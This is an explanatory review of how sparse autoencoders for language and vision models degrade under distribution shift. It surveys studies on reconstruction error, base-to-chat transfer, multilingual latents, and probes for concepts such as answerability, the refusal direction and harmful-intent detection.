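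Loss is hard to compare across kinds of text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested an SAE for Qwen2.5-7B on general web pages and on chemistry. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, the model's loss was 2.39 on web pages and 0.94 on chemistry, although the SAE explained less of the variance in chemistry (0.571 against 0.719). The chemistry text was probably easier to predict. Subtracting the model's loss without the SAE helps, but reconstruction errors also raise the loss more on some tasks than on others. *Llama Scope* gives this as the likely reason one of its SAEs raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the chat version.

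A small rise in loss also doesn't guarantee a faithful reconstruction. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), all four language models predicted text better from the SAE reconstructions than from their own activations, with loss recovered ranging from 1.03 to 1.33. A perfect reconstruction would score exactly 1, so these reconstructions must have differed from the activations in ways that helped prediction. Loss can also be a poor guide to performance on a task. Researchers substituted reconstructions into GPT-2 Small on 1,000 questions that ask for the last word of a passage. The rise in loss had much the same distribution whether or not the model's answer became wrong.

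The last measurement is the average number of active latents per token, often written L0. An SAE can keep its error down on unfamiliar text by activating more latents, so the two need to be read together. In a TopK SAE, L0 is fixed at k, so it can't be used to detect a problem. In any SAE, the wrong latents may be active even when L0 is normal.

### Separating shift from harder data

An SAE's error can be higher on the target data because of distribution shift, or because the text is harder for any SAE to reconstruct, for example when more concepts are active at once. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator trains a second SAE on the target data, with the same width, sparsity and number of training tokens as the first, and tests both on target text that neither was trained on.

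Suppose, using invented figures, that the original SAE has an unexplained variance of 0.20 on its own data and 0.28 on the target data, while the target-trained SAE has 0.25 on the target data. Of the 0.08 rise, 0.05 is due to the target data being harder to reconstruct, since it remains even with an SAE trained on that data. The other 0.03 is due to distribution shift, since training on the target data would have removed it.

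If the second SAE is wider, uses more latents or trains for longer, it will have a lower error for reasons unrelated to the text, and the shift will look larger than it is. Because a difference of 0.03 is small, each SAE is also worth training from several random seeds.

The difficulty can be negative. Narrow text contains fewer concepts, so an SAE trained only on it can devote all its latents to them. The table shows how large this effect can be. It gives unexplained variance for an SAE that Koriagin and colleagues trained on English educational web pages and tested on three other kinds of text, and for copies they fine-tuned on each kind. The last two columns apply the subtraction above.

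| Test text | Original SAE | SAE fine-tuned on the test text | Difficulty | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 0.281 | | | |
| UN debates | 0.307 | 0.150 | −0.131 | 0.157 |
| Chemistry | 0.429 | 0.163 | −0.118 | 0.266 |
| Russian | 0.545 | 0.171 | −0.110 | 0.374 |

Shift therefore accounts for more than the entire rise. But the comparison is unequal, because the fine-tuned copies started from the original SAE and trained on another billion tokens. The shift column also includes the benefit of specialising, which no general-purpose SAE could match. A third SAE, trained on a mixture of web pages and target text, would show how much of the gap a general-purpose SAE could close.

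The original SAE did worst on Japanese, with an unexplained variance of 0.652. On five other European languages, its unexplained variance ranged from 0.432 for Dutch to 0.490 for Polish. But a change of language does not always cause such losses. When Koriagin and colleagues tested a Llama Scope SAE, its error rose only from 0.328 on English web pages to 0.343 on Russian, and it did much worse on chemistry, at 0.449. The two SAEs were trained differently and for different language models, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but the results show that an evaluator cannot predict the loss from the kind of text alone.

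### Web text, chat text and the refusal direction

An experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat comes close to the matched design. Researchers trained one SAE on the model's activations on the Pile (mostly web text) and another on its activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M (conversations between people and chatbots). Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | Unexplained variance | Rise in loss | Active latents |
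|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Web text | 0.192 | 0.280 | 63 |
| Web text | Chat | 0.246 | 0.502 | 75 |
| Chat | Chat | 0.188 | 0.390 | 57 |
| Chat | Web text | 0.259 | 0.616 | 71 |

Each SAE reconstructed its own data about equally well, so chat was no harder to reconstruct than web text. The web-trained SAE's extra error on chat was therefore all due to shift. The true effect is probably larger, because this SAE also used 18 more latents per token than the chat-trained one. For the web-trained SAE, the rise in loss was 0.222 higher on chat than on web text, but about half of that difference arose because chat was harder by this metric. Evaluators should therefore name the metric when reporting how much of a drop in quality is due to shift. The tests used only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens each, and one SAE per dataset.

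The researchers then tested whether an SAE preserves the refusal direction, which matters for safety. This direction is the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. They computed the same difference from each SAE's reconstructions and compared it with the original. The chat-trained SAE's version was closer in both direction and length. It was also much sparser. When they rebuilt the refusal direction from each SAE's most relevant latents, they needed more than 32 latents from the web-trained SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat-trained one.

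The training text affected reconstruction of the refusal direction more than the choice of model did. An SAE trained on the activations of the base model (the version without chat training) from chat text reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from web text. An SAE trained on only 100 million tokens of users' instructions, without the replies, also did better than the SAE trained on 400 million tokens of web text. The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so devoting one of about 32,000 latents to them would do little to lower the average error. These comparisons favour the training data as the explanation, but they do not show whether the damage is in the encoder or the dictionary.

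### From base models to fine-tuned ones

Most public SAEs are for base models, but evaluators usually study chat models. When a base-model SAE is used on a chat model in conversation, both the text and the model differ from those it was trained on. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Feature Drift*. They trained TopK SAEs on 2 billion tokens of web text, at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, 100 of them active. Running the base model on chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model as well added 2–3%.

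They also trained SAEs on the chat models and chat text. The base-model SAEs did about 9% worse than these, slightly more than the total rise of 7–8%. So chat was no harder to reconstruct, and the whole rise came from distribution shift, as in the Qwen1.5 experiment. The 9% is probably an underestimate, because the chat-trained SAEs had only 0.5 billion training tokens.

The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no degradation. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make the base and chat models more alike. This explains why changing the model had little effect, but it explains less well why changing the text also had little effect, because the SAEs for Qwen were trained on the same web text as the others.

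Transfer may succeed because base and chat models have similar activations. Galichin and colleagues compared the two models' activations on identical web text and found a cosine similarity below 0.9 at 13–17% of tokens. On these tokens, the SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, with a squared error 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations. But the SAE often used different latents for the two models. Of the latents active for either model, only 10% to 50% were active for both.

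Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts are active and adds few new ones, a pattern they call feature drift. If they are right, a base model's dictionary remains useful after chat training. The evidence for this is reasonable, since the dictionary's directions rebuild most of the chat activations. The evidence about individual concepts is weaker, because low overlap could also mean that the encoder responds wrongly to the chat model's activations. Galichin and colleagues rule this out because overall reconstruction stays good, but a wrong set of latents can also reconstruct an activation well.

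In their refusal test on Gemma-2-2B, they picked the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and found the combination that best matched the refusal direction. The cosine similarity was only 0.51, which leaves about 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. When they chose the latents using the base model's activations instead, the similarity was 0.34, and only 5 of the 64 latents were the same.

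*Llama Scope* reports easier transfer. When its SAEs, trained on a base model, were applied to the chat model on 4,000 conversations, neither the loss they added nor the number of active latents rose significantly, except at the last layer. These measures are less strict than unexplained variance, so the result is compatible with a modest increase in it, like the one Galichin and colleagues found.

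Fine-tuning for code or mathematics can do far more damage. In another experiment, researchers took SAEs trained on base models and tested them on fine-tuned versions of those models: Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, and the first Gemma 2B fine-tuned for Python. They used the same text as in the SAEs' training, so only the model changed. On Mistral, the variance explained fell from 0.68 to 0.58, while the rise in loss barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.16. On Gemma, the rise in loss went from 0.51 to 4.21, and the variance explained fell from 0.97 to about −10, so the squared error was about eleven times that of always guessing the average activation.

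The subject matter is unlikely to be the main reason. The Python model came from Gemma's chat version, whose weights were already unusually far from the base model's. The average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned activations was 0.67 for Gemma and 0.96 for Mistral. This comparison takes only a few minutes and gives an early indication of whether an SAE will transfer, but it is not always reliable, as the natural language autoencoders discussed earlier show. The researchers did not test either model on code or mathematics, so an evaluator who works with such text would face a change in the text as well as the model.

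### Longer contexts

Reconstruction can also fail on familiar text if the passages are longer than those in training. Researchers took SAEs for GPT-2 Small that had been trained on 128-token passages and tested them on 1,024-token passages from the same web corpus. The SAEs behaved normally up to position 128, but after that the error, the number of active latents and the rise in loss all climbed steeply, most of all in the early layers. The SAEs for some later layers continued to work well until about position 200.

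The activations were barely smaller at late positions, so their size does not explain the failure. At the first layer, the likely cause is that GPT-2 adds a different vector to the token's own vector at each position, and the SAE had never trained on the vectors for positions beyond 128. In later layers, these position vectors contribute only a small part of the activation, and the cause of the error is less clear.

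*Llama Scope* found a much milder effect with SAEs trained on passages of 1,024 tokens. On 166 long documents, each cut to 8,192 tokens, the error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. The number of active latents rose from 50 to 55, and the degradation had levelled off by the end. The documents also came from a different collection, so part of the 12% may be due to the different text rather than the greater length. The GPT-2 experiment avoided this problem by comparing early and late positions within the same documents.

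### SAEs trained only on medical text

O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 clinical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens, using layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. These medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs at every level of sparsity, and also recovered more of the loss.

The result suggests that general SAEs lose a good deal of reconstruction quality on specialised text, but it shows only roughly how much. Most of the examples were exam questions in a uniform format, which makes them easier to reconstruct than hospital notes would be. Training used 49 million tokens, nearly the whole dataset, which left little unseen text for testing. The study also does not make a comparison with Gemma Scope's error on general text, which would be needed to separate the effect of distribution shift from the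 difficulty of the text itself.

O'Neill and colleagues then fitted a linear map to predict each SAE's reconstruction error from the activation. If the map predicts well, the error contains directions that a dictionary could have represented. Gemma Scope's error was easier to predict than the medical SAEs' error, which was smaller and more nonlinear. They infer that the dictionaries of general SAEs lack latents for many medical features. The result fits that explanation, but an encoder that fails to activate a suitable latent also leaves that latent's direction in the error.

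### Can a rise in error serve as a warning?

If unfamiliar inputs raise the error, an evaluator could use the error to detect them. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea. They trained a small GPT-2 model and its SAEs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They then added typos, one per affected word, by swapping neighbouring letters, hitting a nearby key or changing capitals. The model read text one character at a time, so the typos did not change how the text was split into tokens. The number of different latents active in a passage rose almost in proportion to the share of words with typos, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had one.

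Their warning signal, the energy score, combines the reconstruction error with the activity of rare latents:

F(y) = ‖y − ŷ‖² / s + Σ hᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median error on the training data, hᵢ is the strength of latent i, and pᵢ is the fraction of training inputs on which that latent fires. A latent that fires on one input in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9, and one that fires on half of all inputs has a weight of zero. The average score was 528 for clean stories, 558 for modern poetry, 569 for stories with typos in half the words, and 600 for Shakespeare.

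The score distinguishes heavily shifted text from clean text well, but mildly shifted text only partly. A passage with typos in 80% of its words scored higher than a clean passage 99.9% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a passage with typos in 20% of its words. Two standard alternatives did worse at the 20% level. The rate was 76% for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the training average, and 57% for the entropy of the model's predictions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for clean text and text with typos overlapped more, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to the model's more varied training data.

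They also found that jailbreaks that worked on Llama activated more latents at the end of the prompt than jailbreaks that failed. A classifier using only the number of extra latents distinguished the two with 68% accuracy. Always guessing failure would have been right for 54% of the prompts they collected.

Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra latents as spurious concepts that the language model infers from unfamiliar input. The encoder might also produce them by encoding activations incorrectly, as happened with the unit for concept 1 in the four-concept example. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the small model and its SAEs were trained on the same stories and typos were new to both. The difference matters to an evaluator because, under the first explanation, the SAE accurately represents an error in the model rather than introducing its own.

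A rise in error is therefore a useful warning, particularly for a whole dataset, where averaging over many passages makes small shifts visible. The evaluator can set a threshold using held-out text from the SAE's training distribution. Suresh and colleagues used a score that combines error with latent activity. In the small model, a threshold two standard deviations above the average score correctly classified 97.7% of clean passages and 99.8% of those with typos in 80% of words. These results do not show how well error would work alone, and Suresh and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on the kind and strength of the shift.

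A normal reconstruction error is much less informative than a high one. The signal of distribution shift depends on the input being hard to reconstruct or needing unusual latents, and a new combination of familiar concepts may meet neither condition.

### Why accurate reconstruction does not show that the features are right

Unexplained variance is an average, so rare concepts hardly affect it. Suppose, for illustration, that a concept occurs on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens. Missing the concept completely would add only 0.00001 to an SAE's unexplained variance. In a real example, the web-trained and chat-trained SAEs differed far more in how they represented the refusal direction than in their overall scores.

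An SAE can also reconstruct an activation from the wrong concepts, because two different codes can give the same reconstruction, as in the toy example with three concepts in two dimensions. In real SAEs, absorption likewise keeps a general latent from firing without making the reconstruction worse.

SAEs trained from different random seeds show this on a larger scale. Suresh and colleagues repeated their typo experiments with SAEs trained from other seeds and got nearly identical energy scores, although they note that such SAEs learn different sets of latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that SAEs can function well without learning reproducible features. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs learn less consistent features across seeds when their training data go beyond what the language model was trained on.

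An evaluator interested in a particular concept can get a more relevant figure by repeating the refusal test for that concept. This takes two sets of target texts, one with the concept and one without, that are otherwise matched as closely as possible. The difference between their average activations gives a direction, and the difference between their average reconstructions shows how much of that direction the reconstructions preserve. If most of it is missing, the concept's latents cannot be representing it. Even if most of it is preserved, it may be spread over dozens of latents, none of which tracks the concept. Checking for this requires testing each latent against labelled examples.

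## Checking whether a feature still tracks its concept

A label such as "living rooms" predicts that the latent will fire on text about living rooms, whether in an English novel or a French property advert. The next test checks whether this still holds when the wording, language or subject matter changes. It needs only a few hundred labelled examples and is worth running even if the SAE reconstructs the target data well.

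### How to run the test

The evaluator needs an original labelled set for choosing latents and at least one shifted set with the same labels. Translating or paraphrasing the original examples is usually better than collecting new ones, because it changes only the language or the wording.

On the original set, the evaluator compares each latent's average strength on examples with and without the concept, keeps the latents with the largest differences, and fits a simple classifier to them. The evaluator then freezes everything, including the choice of latents, and applies the classifier to the shifted set. Choosing new latents for the shifted set would hide any failure of the original ones to track the concept.

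Most studies score the classifier by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Ties count as half, so a latent that fires on a fraction p of the positive examples and on no negative ones has an AUC of

p + (1 − p)/2

A latent that misses 72% of the positive examples can still have an AUC of 0.64. AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold. If a latent fires half as strongly in French but still ranks the examples correctly, its AUC stays the same, but a threshold set on English text could miss most of the positive French examples. Evaluators who want to use the latent as an alarm should therefore also report its miss rate at the frozen threshold.

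The last step is to train a probe on the raw activations of the same original examples, bypassing the SAE, and test it on the same shifted set. If both classifiers get worse by a similar amount, the likely causes are the language model or misleading cues in the original examples. If only the classifier on latents gets worse, the activations still contained a usable signal that the chosen latents did not carry. A linear probe can outperform the SAE and still be unreliable, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that linear probes also fail when there are more concepts than dimensions and the concepts combine in new ways.

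### The "living room" latent

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest version of this test. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each prompt. They compared SAE probes, which used 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents, with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. On ordinary test data, the SAE probes offered no benefit. When the researchers chose the method with the best validation score for each task, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. SAE probes also did not help on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

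Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression on the raw activations, and logistic regression generalised better overall to shifted data. They used or built shifted versions of eight of their tasks and tested the probes on 300 examples of each. In three of these tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room", "social security" or "control group", and the shifted versions were in a different language. Three more tasks asked about historical figures, and the shifted versions altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. For the last two, which tested grammar and logical entailment, they used existing, harder versions.

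An SAE probe can fail when the language of the text changes. Latent 122774 is automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations of the prompts was 0.64. Kantamneni and colleagues then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any translation, and it did not fire on the French one at all.

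They had considered another explanation, that SAE probes fail because they include spurious latents, which match the label in the training data by coincidence. To test it, they took the eight latents that best separated the classes in each of three tasks, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. They then removed latents from the bottom of the ranking. Going from eight latents to one raised the shifted AUC by 0.024 on "living room" and by 0.052 on entailment. On the third task, whether a historical figure was a politician, they report that pruning failed and that the task needs all eight latents. (One passage gives the change on this task as an increase of 0.077, which contradicts that conclusion.)

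These gains are much smaller than the losses from the shift, so spurious latents are unlikely to be the main cause. The language model's ranking was also imperfect. In the "living room" task, it put a latent for laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the highest shifted AUC of the eight, at 0.648. Its lead is probably noise, because an AUC near 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.03 on 300 examples, if half of them are positive.

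Wrong labels in the test data can also lower a score. Three language models labelled 1,000 sentences from the grammar dataset, and their majority label differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the majority label far more often than logistic regression did.

The probe's data shifted in all eight tasks, and in the translated ones the featuriser's data probably shifted too. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained these SAEs on text like that used to pretrain Gemma 1, which was mostly English. Featuriser shift is therefore a plausible reason for the failure of the "living room" latent, but the experiment does not show that amortisation is the cause. The encoder may fail to detect a direction present in the French activation. Alternatively, the dictionary may have a direction only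 for the English phrase, or the language model may represent the phrase differently in French. Solving for the codes of the French activations with the same dictionary would help to separate these explanations, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not do this.

### The same sentence in two scripts

The "living room" latent might not be typical. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how often such failures happen using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one into the other without losing anything, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in script.

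Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma-3-27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and encoded the last token's activation using SAEs with 16,384 latents. The latents' labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory where a language model writes each label after reading the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. Karne kept latents that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content rather than, say, punctuation. If such a latent did not fire on another version of the same sentence, Karne counted a miss. The table gives the percentage of misses.

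| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the latents missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin-script ones (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The label is accurate for the texts it came from but doesn't cover this exception.

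The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than it looks. Karne chose latents that fired on the English and Russian texts, which gives those languages an advantage. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem, because Karne used neither Serbian version to choose the latents. A related, more general latent may also have fired in place of the missing one. These SAEs activate only 10 to 20 latents per token, so there is little room for both.

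Many latents carry over between languages. Karne measured the overlap between two texts as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either. It averaged 0.73 for the same sentence in the two Serbian scripts and 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. But the model doesn't necessarily use a latent that fires in many languages. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 22 multilingual latents in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 passed a strict discovery test, but only one had robust causal effects when the researchers intervened on it.

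Karne attributes the misses to training coverage. English accounts for 40–45% of pages in recent web crawls, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, most of it probably in Latin script. The miss rates follow the same order. Serbian Cyrillic is presumably rare in the SAEs' training text, so this looks like featuriser shift, but it is just as rare in the language model's training data. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found weaker SAE activity in less common languages and suggests that the model is more responsible than the SAE. The script gap gives this view some support because it grows with depth, from absent at layer 16 to large at layer 53. Each layer has its own SAE, and if all of them were trained on the same text, a shortage of Cyrillic in that text would not by itself explain the difference between layers. A probe on the raw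 activations of the Cyrillic sentences would help to show whether the model or the SAE is responsible.

### A missing feature or a failed search

When the chosen latents fail on shifted data, the SAE may have no suitable latent, or it may have one that the evaluator did not choose. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found clear signs of the second problem. They studied answerability (whether a question can be answered from the information given) because it takes very different forms in different domains.

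They searched Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2, with 131,072 latents each, for single latents that predicted answerability on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions. At layer 31, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with about 0.9 for a linear probe on the activations. Heindrich and colleagues then tested both on four other datasets:

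- questions in the style of SQuAD, from a dataset called IDK
- yes-or-no questions about a passage, from BoolQ
- equations, some with an undefined variable
- questions about the age of a person, who was either a celebrity or someone with an unfamiliar name

The linear probe and the latents both transferred unevenly. The probe and several latents did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, and some did fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. When Heindrich and colleagues trained on BoolQ instead, results on the other datasets could become considerably worse. They suspect this was due to the quality of BoolQ's unanswerable questions, which came from pairing passages with questions about similar passages and so covered only one kind of unanswerability.

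Using several latents at once raised accuracy on SQuAD but did no better on the other datasets than the best single latent. At layer 20, where the latents chosen on SQuAD transferred worse, Heindrich and colleagues searched again using labels from the other datasets. In the same SAE, they found good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions that the standard search on SQuAD had missed.

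That result does not show that the SAE has a general latent for answerability, because a latent that fires on unfamiliar names would do well on the celebrity questions without representing answerability. To show that a general latent exists, the evaluator would need to find a single latent that works on every dataset.

An evaluator can distinguish these possibilities by repeating the search with labels from the target data and training a new probe on the raw activations of the same examples.

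| Latents chosen on original data | Latents chosen again on target data | Raw-activation probe trained on target data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | good | good | The SAE has useful latents for the target data, but the first search did not find them |
| poor | poor | good | The activations contain the concept, but no small set of latents tracks it |
| poor | poor | poor | The model may not represent the concept in a linearly readable way, or the labels may be wrong |

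The new search needs separate examples for choosing latents and for scoring them. Even if none of the 131,072 latents were related to the concept, the best one could reach an AUC of about 0.65 on 300 examples by chance.

Heindrich and colleagues deliberately changed only the probe's data. All the tests were in English with fixed SAEs, and nobody measured whether equations or celebrity questions were less well represented in the SAEs' training data than SQuAD passages. The linear probe, which uses no encoder, was also unreliable. The results are therefore strong evidence about how to choose latents but weak evidence about amortisation.

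### Harmful intent behind new jailbreaks

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied the training data of both the SAE and the probe. They tried to detect harmful user requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They expected a probe on a few latents to transfer well because it would be less able than a dense probe, which uses the whole activation, to pick up accidental patterns.

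The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. The team added jailbreak text to some harmful requests and turned others into innocent tasks, such as counting the words in the request. The 3,850 shifted test examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that the probes had not trained on. On these, a linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999. Probes on a few latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred less well, contrary to the team's prediction. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, but usually not all of it.

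Smith and colleagues suspected the SAEs' training data, because Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without model replies. They fine-tuned SAEs on real chat data and also trained new ones with chat data in the mix. Both approaches improved the probes, and the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE sometimes came close to the dense probe, but neither approach fully matched it. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

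This is better evidence of featuriser shift than the other probing studies provide, because the probe's data stayed the same while the SAE's changed. The improvement is consistent with the earlier refusal experiment on Qwen1.5, where an SAE trained on chat text also represented a safety concept more compactly. But fine-tuning changes both the encoder and the dictionary, so the experiment does not show which of them caused the problem.

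A second measurement does not depend on which latents are chosen. Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which draw on every active latent, and compared them with dense probes trained on the original activations. For the original SAE, using reconstructions lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the shifted data. For an SAE fine-tuned on chat data, the losses were 0.0024 and 0.039. The reconstructions therefore lacked something that mattered little on familiar prompts but a good deal on new jailbreaks, and fine-tuning restored only a small part of it.

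Sam Marks, who has also worked on SAEs, objected to the team's reading of the results. He expects that even with a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, probes on a few latents might not generalise much better than dense probes. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. The team also says it is now less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat linear probes on shifted data.

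Marks's objection is persuasive for the comparison between sparse and dense probes, but it applies less to the reconstruction result, because a perfect SAE would lose nothing in reconstruction. The team suggests two possible explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may be a single concept that the SAEs learned badly, or it may be a mixture of many concepts that a dense probe can combine and a few latents cannot. In the second case, the latents could all be accurate.

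The SAEs also helped the team find a spurious cue in an early version of the data. One of the best latents fired on question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar cues before running the comparison, which also helped the dense probe. After these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It later released more SAEs, and according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each SAE for a base model now has a version fine-tuned for the chat model.

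### Results that favour SAEs

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic got the opposite result on a similar task in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, then tested them on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The classifier on SAE latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one on raw activations, a wider gap than on the untranslated prompts. Putting a harmless question about pneumonia into text-message spelling also changed the output of the raw-activation classifier, but not that of the latent-based one.

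The SAE in this test had an unusual advantage, since biology made up 90% of its training mix. Bricken and colleagues found that including extra biology text in the featuriser's data improved the classifier on every test set except one made up of human-written prompts, which supports the view that coverage of the subject matters. Adding markers for human and assistant turns to the classifier's data also helped, and they advise using these markers consistently in the data for the language model, the SAE and the classifier. The 0.96 is harder to interpret, because the translated prompts were a shift for the classifier but may not have been one for the SAE, and the paper does not give the languages in the SAE's training text. The result does show that a one-pass encoder can remain useful when the form of the text changes a great deal.

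Kantamneni and colleagues question the baseline that Bricken and colleagues used. Bricken and colleagues took the maximum of each latent over all the tokens in a prompt, and did the same with each entry of the raw activations. This makes sense for latents, where a high value means that a concept appeared somewhere in the prompt, but single entries of an activation seldom have a clear meaning. On 60 of their own datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using the maximum beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%. They did not repeat the comparison on translated prompts, so it is unknown whether the stronger baseline would have closed the gap that Bricken and colleagues found. Bricken and colleagues call their work preliminary, and it covers a single task.

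*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also favours SAE features and includes tests of transfer from English to other languages. The same doubt applies to it because, as Kantamneni and colleagues note, it combines latents from many tokens but compares them with probes on a single token.

A commercial system provides evidence with better baselines. The interpretability company Goodfire built a detector to find personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to the Japanese firm Rakuten's AI agent. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train the probes on synthetic messages and then use them on real ones. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that the SAE probes missed less personal information in real messages than probes on raw activations, including probes that learn which tokens to attend to. In tests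 by language on synthetic messages, the SAE probes did better on Japanese and on mixed data but not on English.

Goodfire had trained the SAE on both English and Japanese web text, so neither language was new to it. The move from synthetic to real messages was mainly probe shift, so the result shows that latents have an advantage under probe shift when the SAE has good coverage. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies, including a larger shift, an SAE with fewer latents, and a task that classifies single tokens instead of whole prompts, but has not established which of them matters.

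Vision models allow a cleaner test of featuriser shift, because researchers can train the SAE and the classifier on the same photographs and then test both on other kinds of image. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained SAEs on the outputs of three image models, then trained linear classifiers on either the original outputs or the SAE codes. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent, and its last column averages the four shifted test sets.

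| Classifier input | Original photos | New photos | Sketches | Difficult photos | Artistic images | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.23 | 75.00 | 62.18 | 58.19 | 75.15 | 67.6 |
| DINOv2 with SAE | 83.84 | 75.46 | 63.38 | 61.83 | 66.31 | 66.7 |
| CLIP | 79.67 | 70.16 | 53.50 | 42.07 | 57.54 | 55.8 |
| CLIP with SAE | 81.85 | 72.54 | 53.83 | 39.56 | 55.77 | 55.4 |
| ResNet | 80.14 | 68.61 | 28.75 | 5.00 | 27.34 | 32.4 |
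| ResNet with SAE | 78.28 | 66.38 | 25.37 | 2.61 | 23.21 | 29.4 |

In tests by Olson and colleagues, SAEs lowered the average score on shifted sets for DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet, although the researchers conclude that SAEs improve generalisation. For DINOv2, the SAE raised scores on three of the four shifted sets, with a gain of 3.6 points on the difficult photographs, but it lowered the score on artistic images by 8.8 points. CLIP's average fell only slightly, while ResNet did worse with the SAE on every set. The researchers attribute the ResNet result to the model having been trained only on ImageNet. They add that more tuning might have raised the scores of the classifiers without SAEs.

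A fixed encoder can therefore do better than the raw outputs on some unfamiliar images and much worse on others. The 8.8 points lost on artistic images are the clearest sign of damage from featuriser shift, because the same SAE slightly improved accuracy on the original photographs. Olson and colleagues did not solve for each artistic image's code individually with the same dictionary, so their results do not show how much of that loss comes from the encoder.

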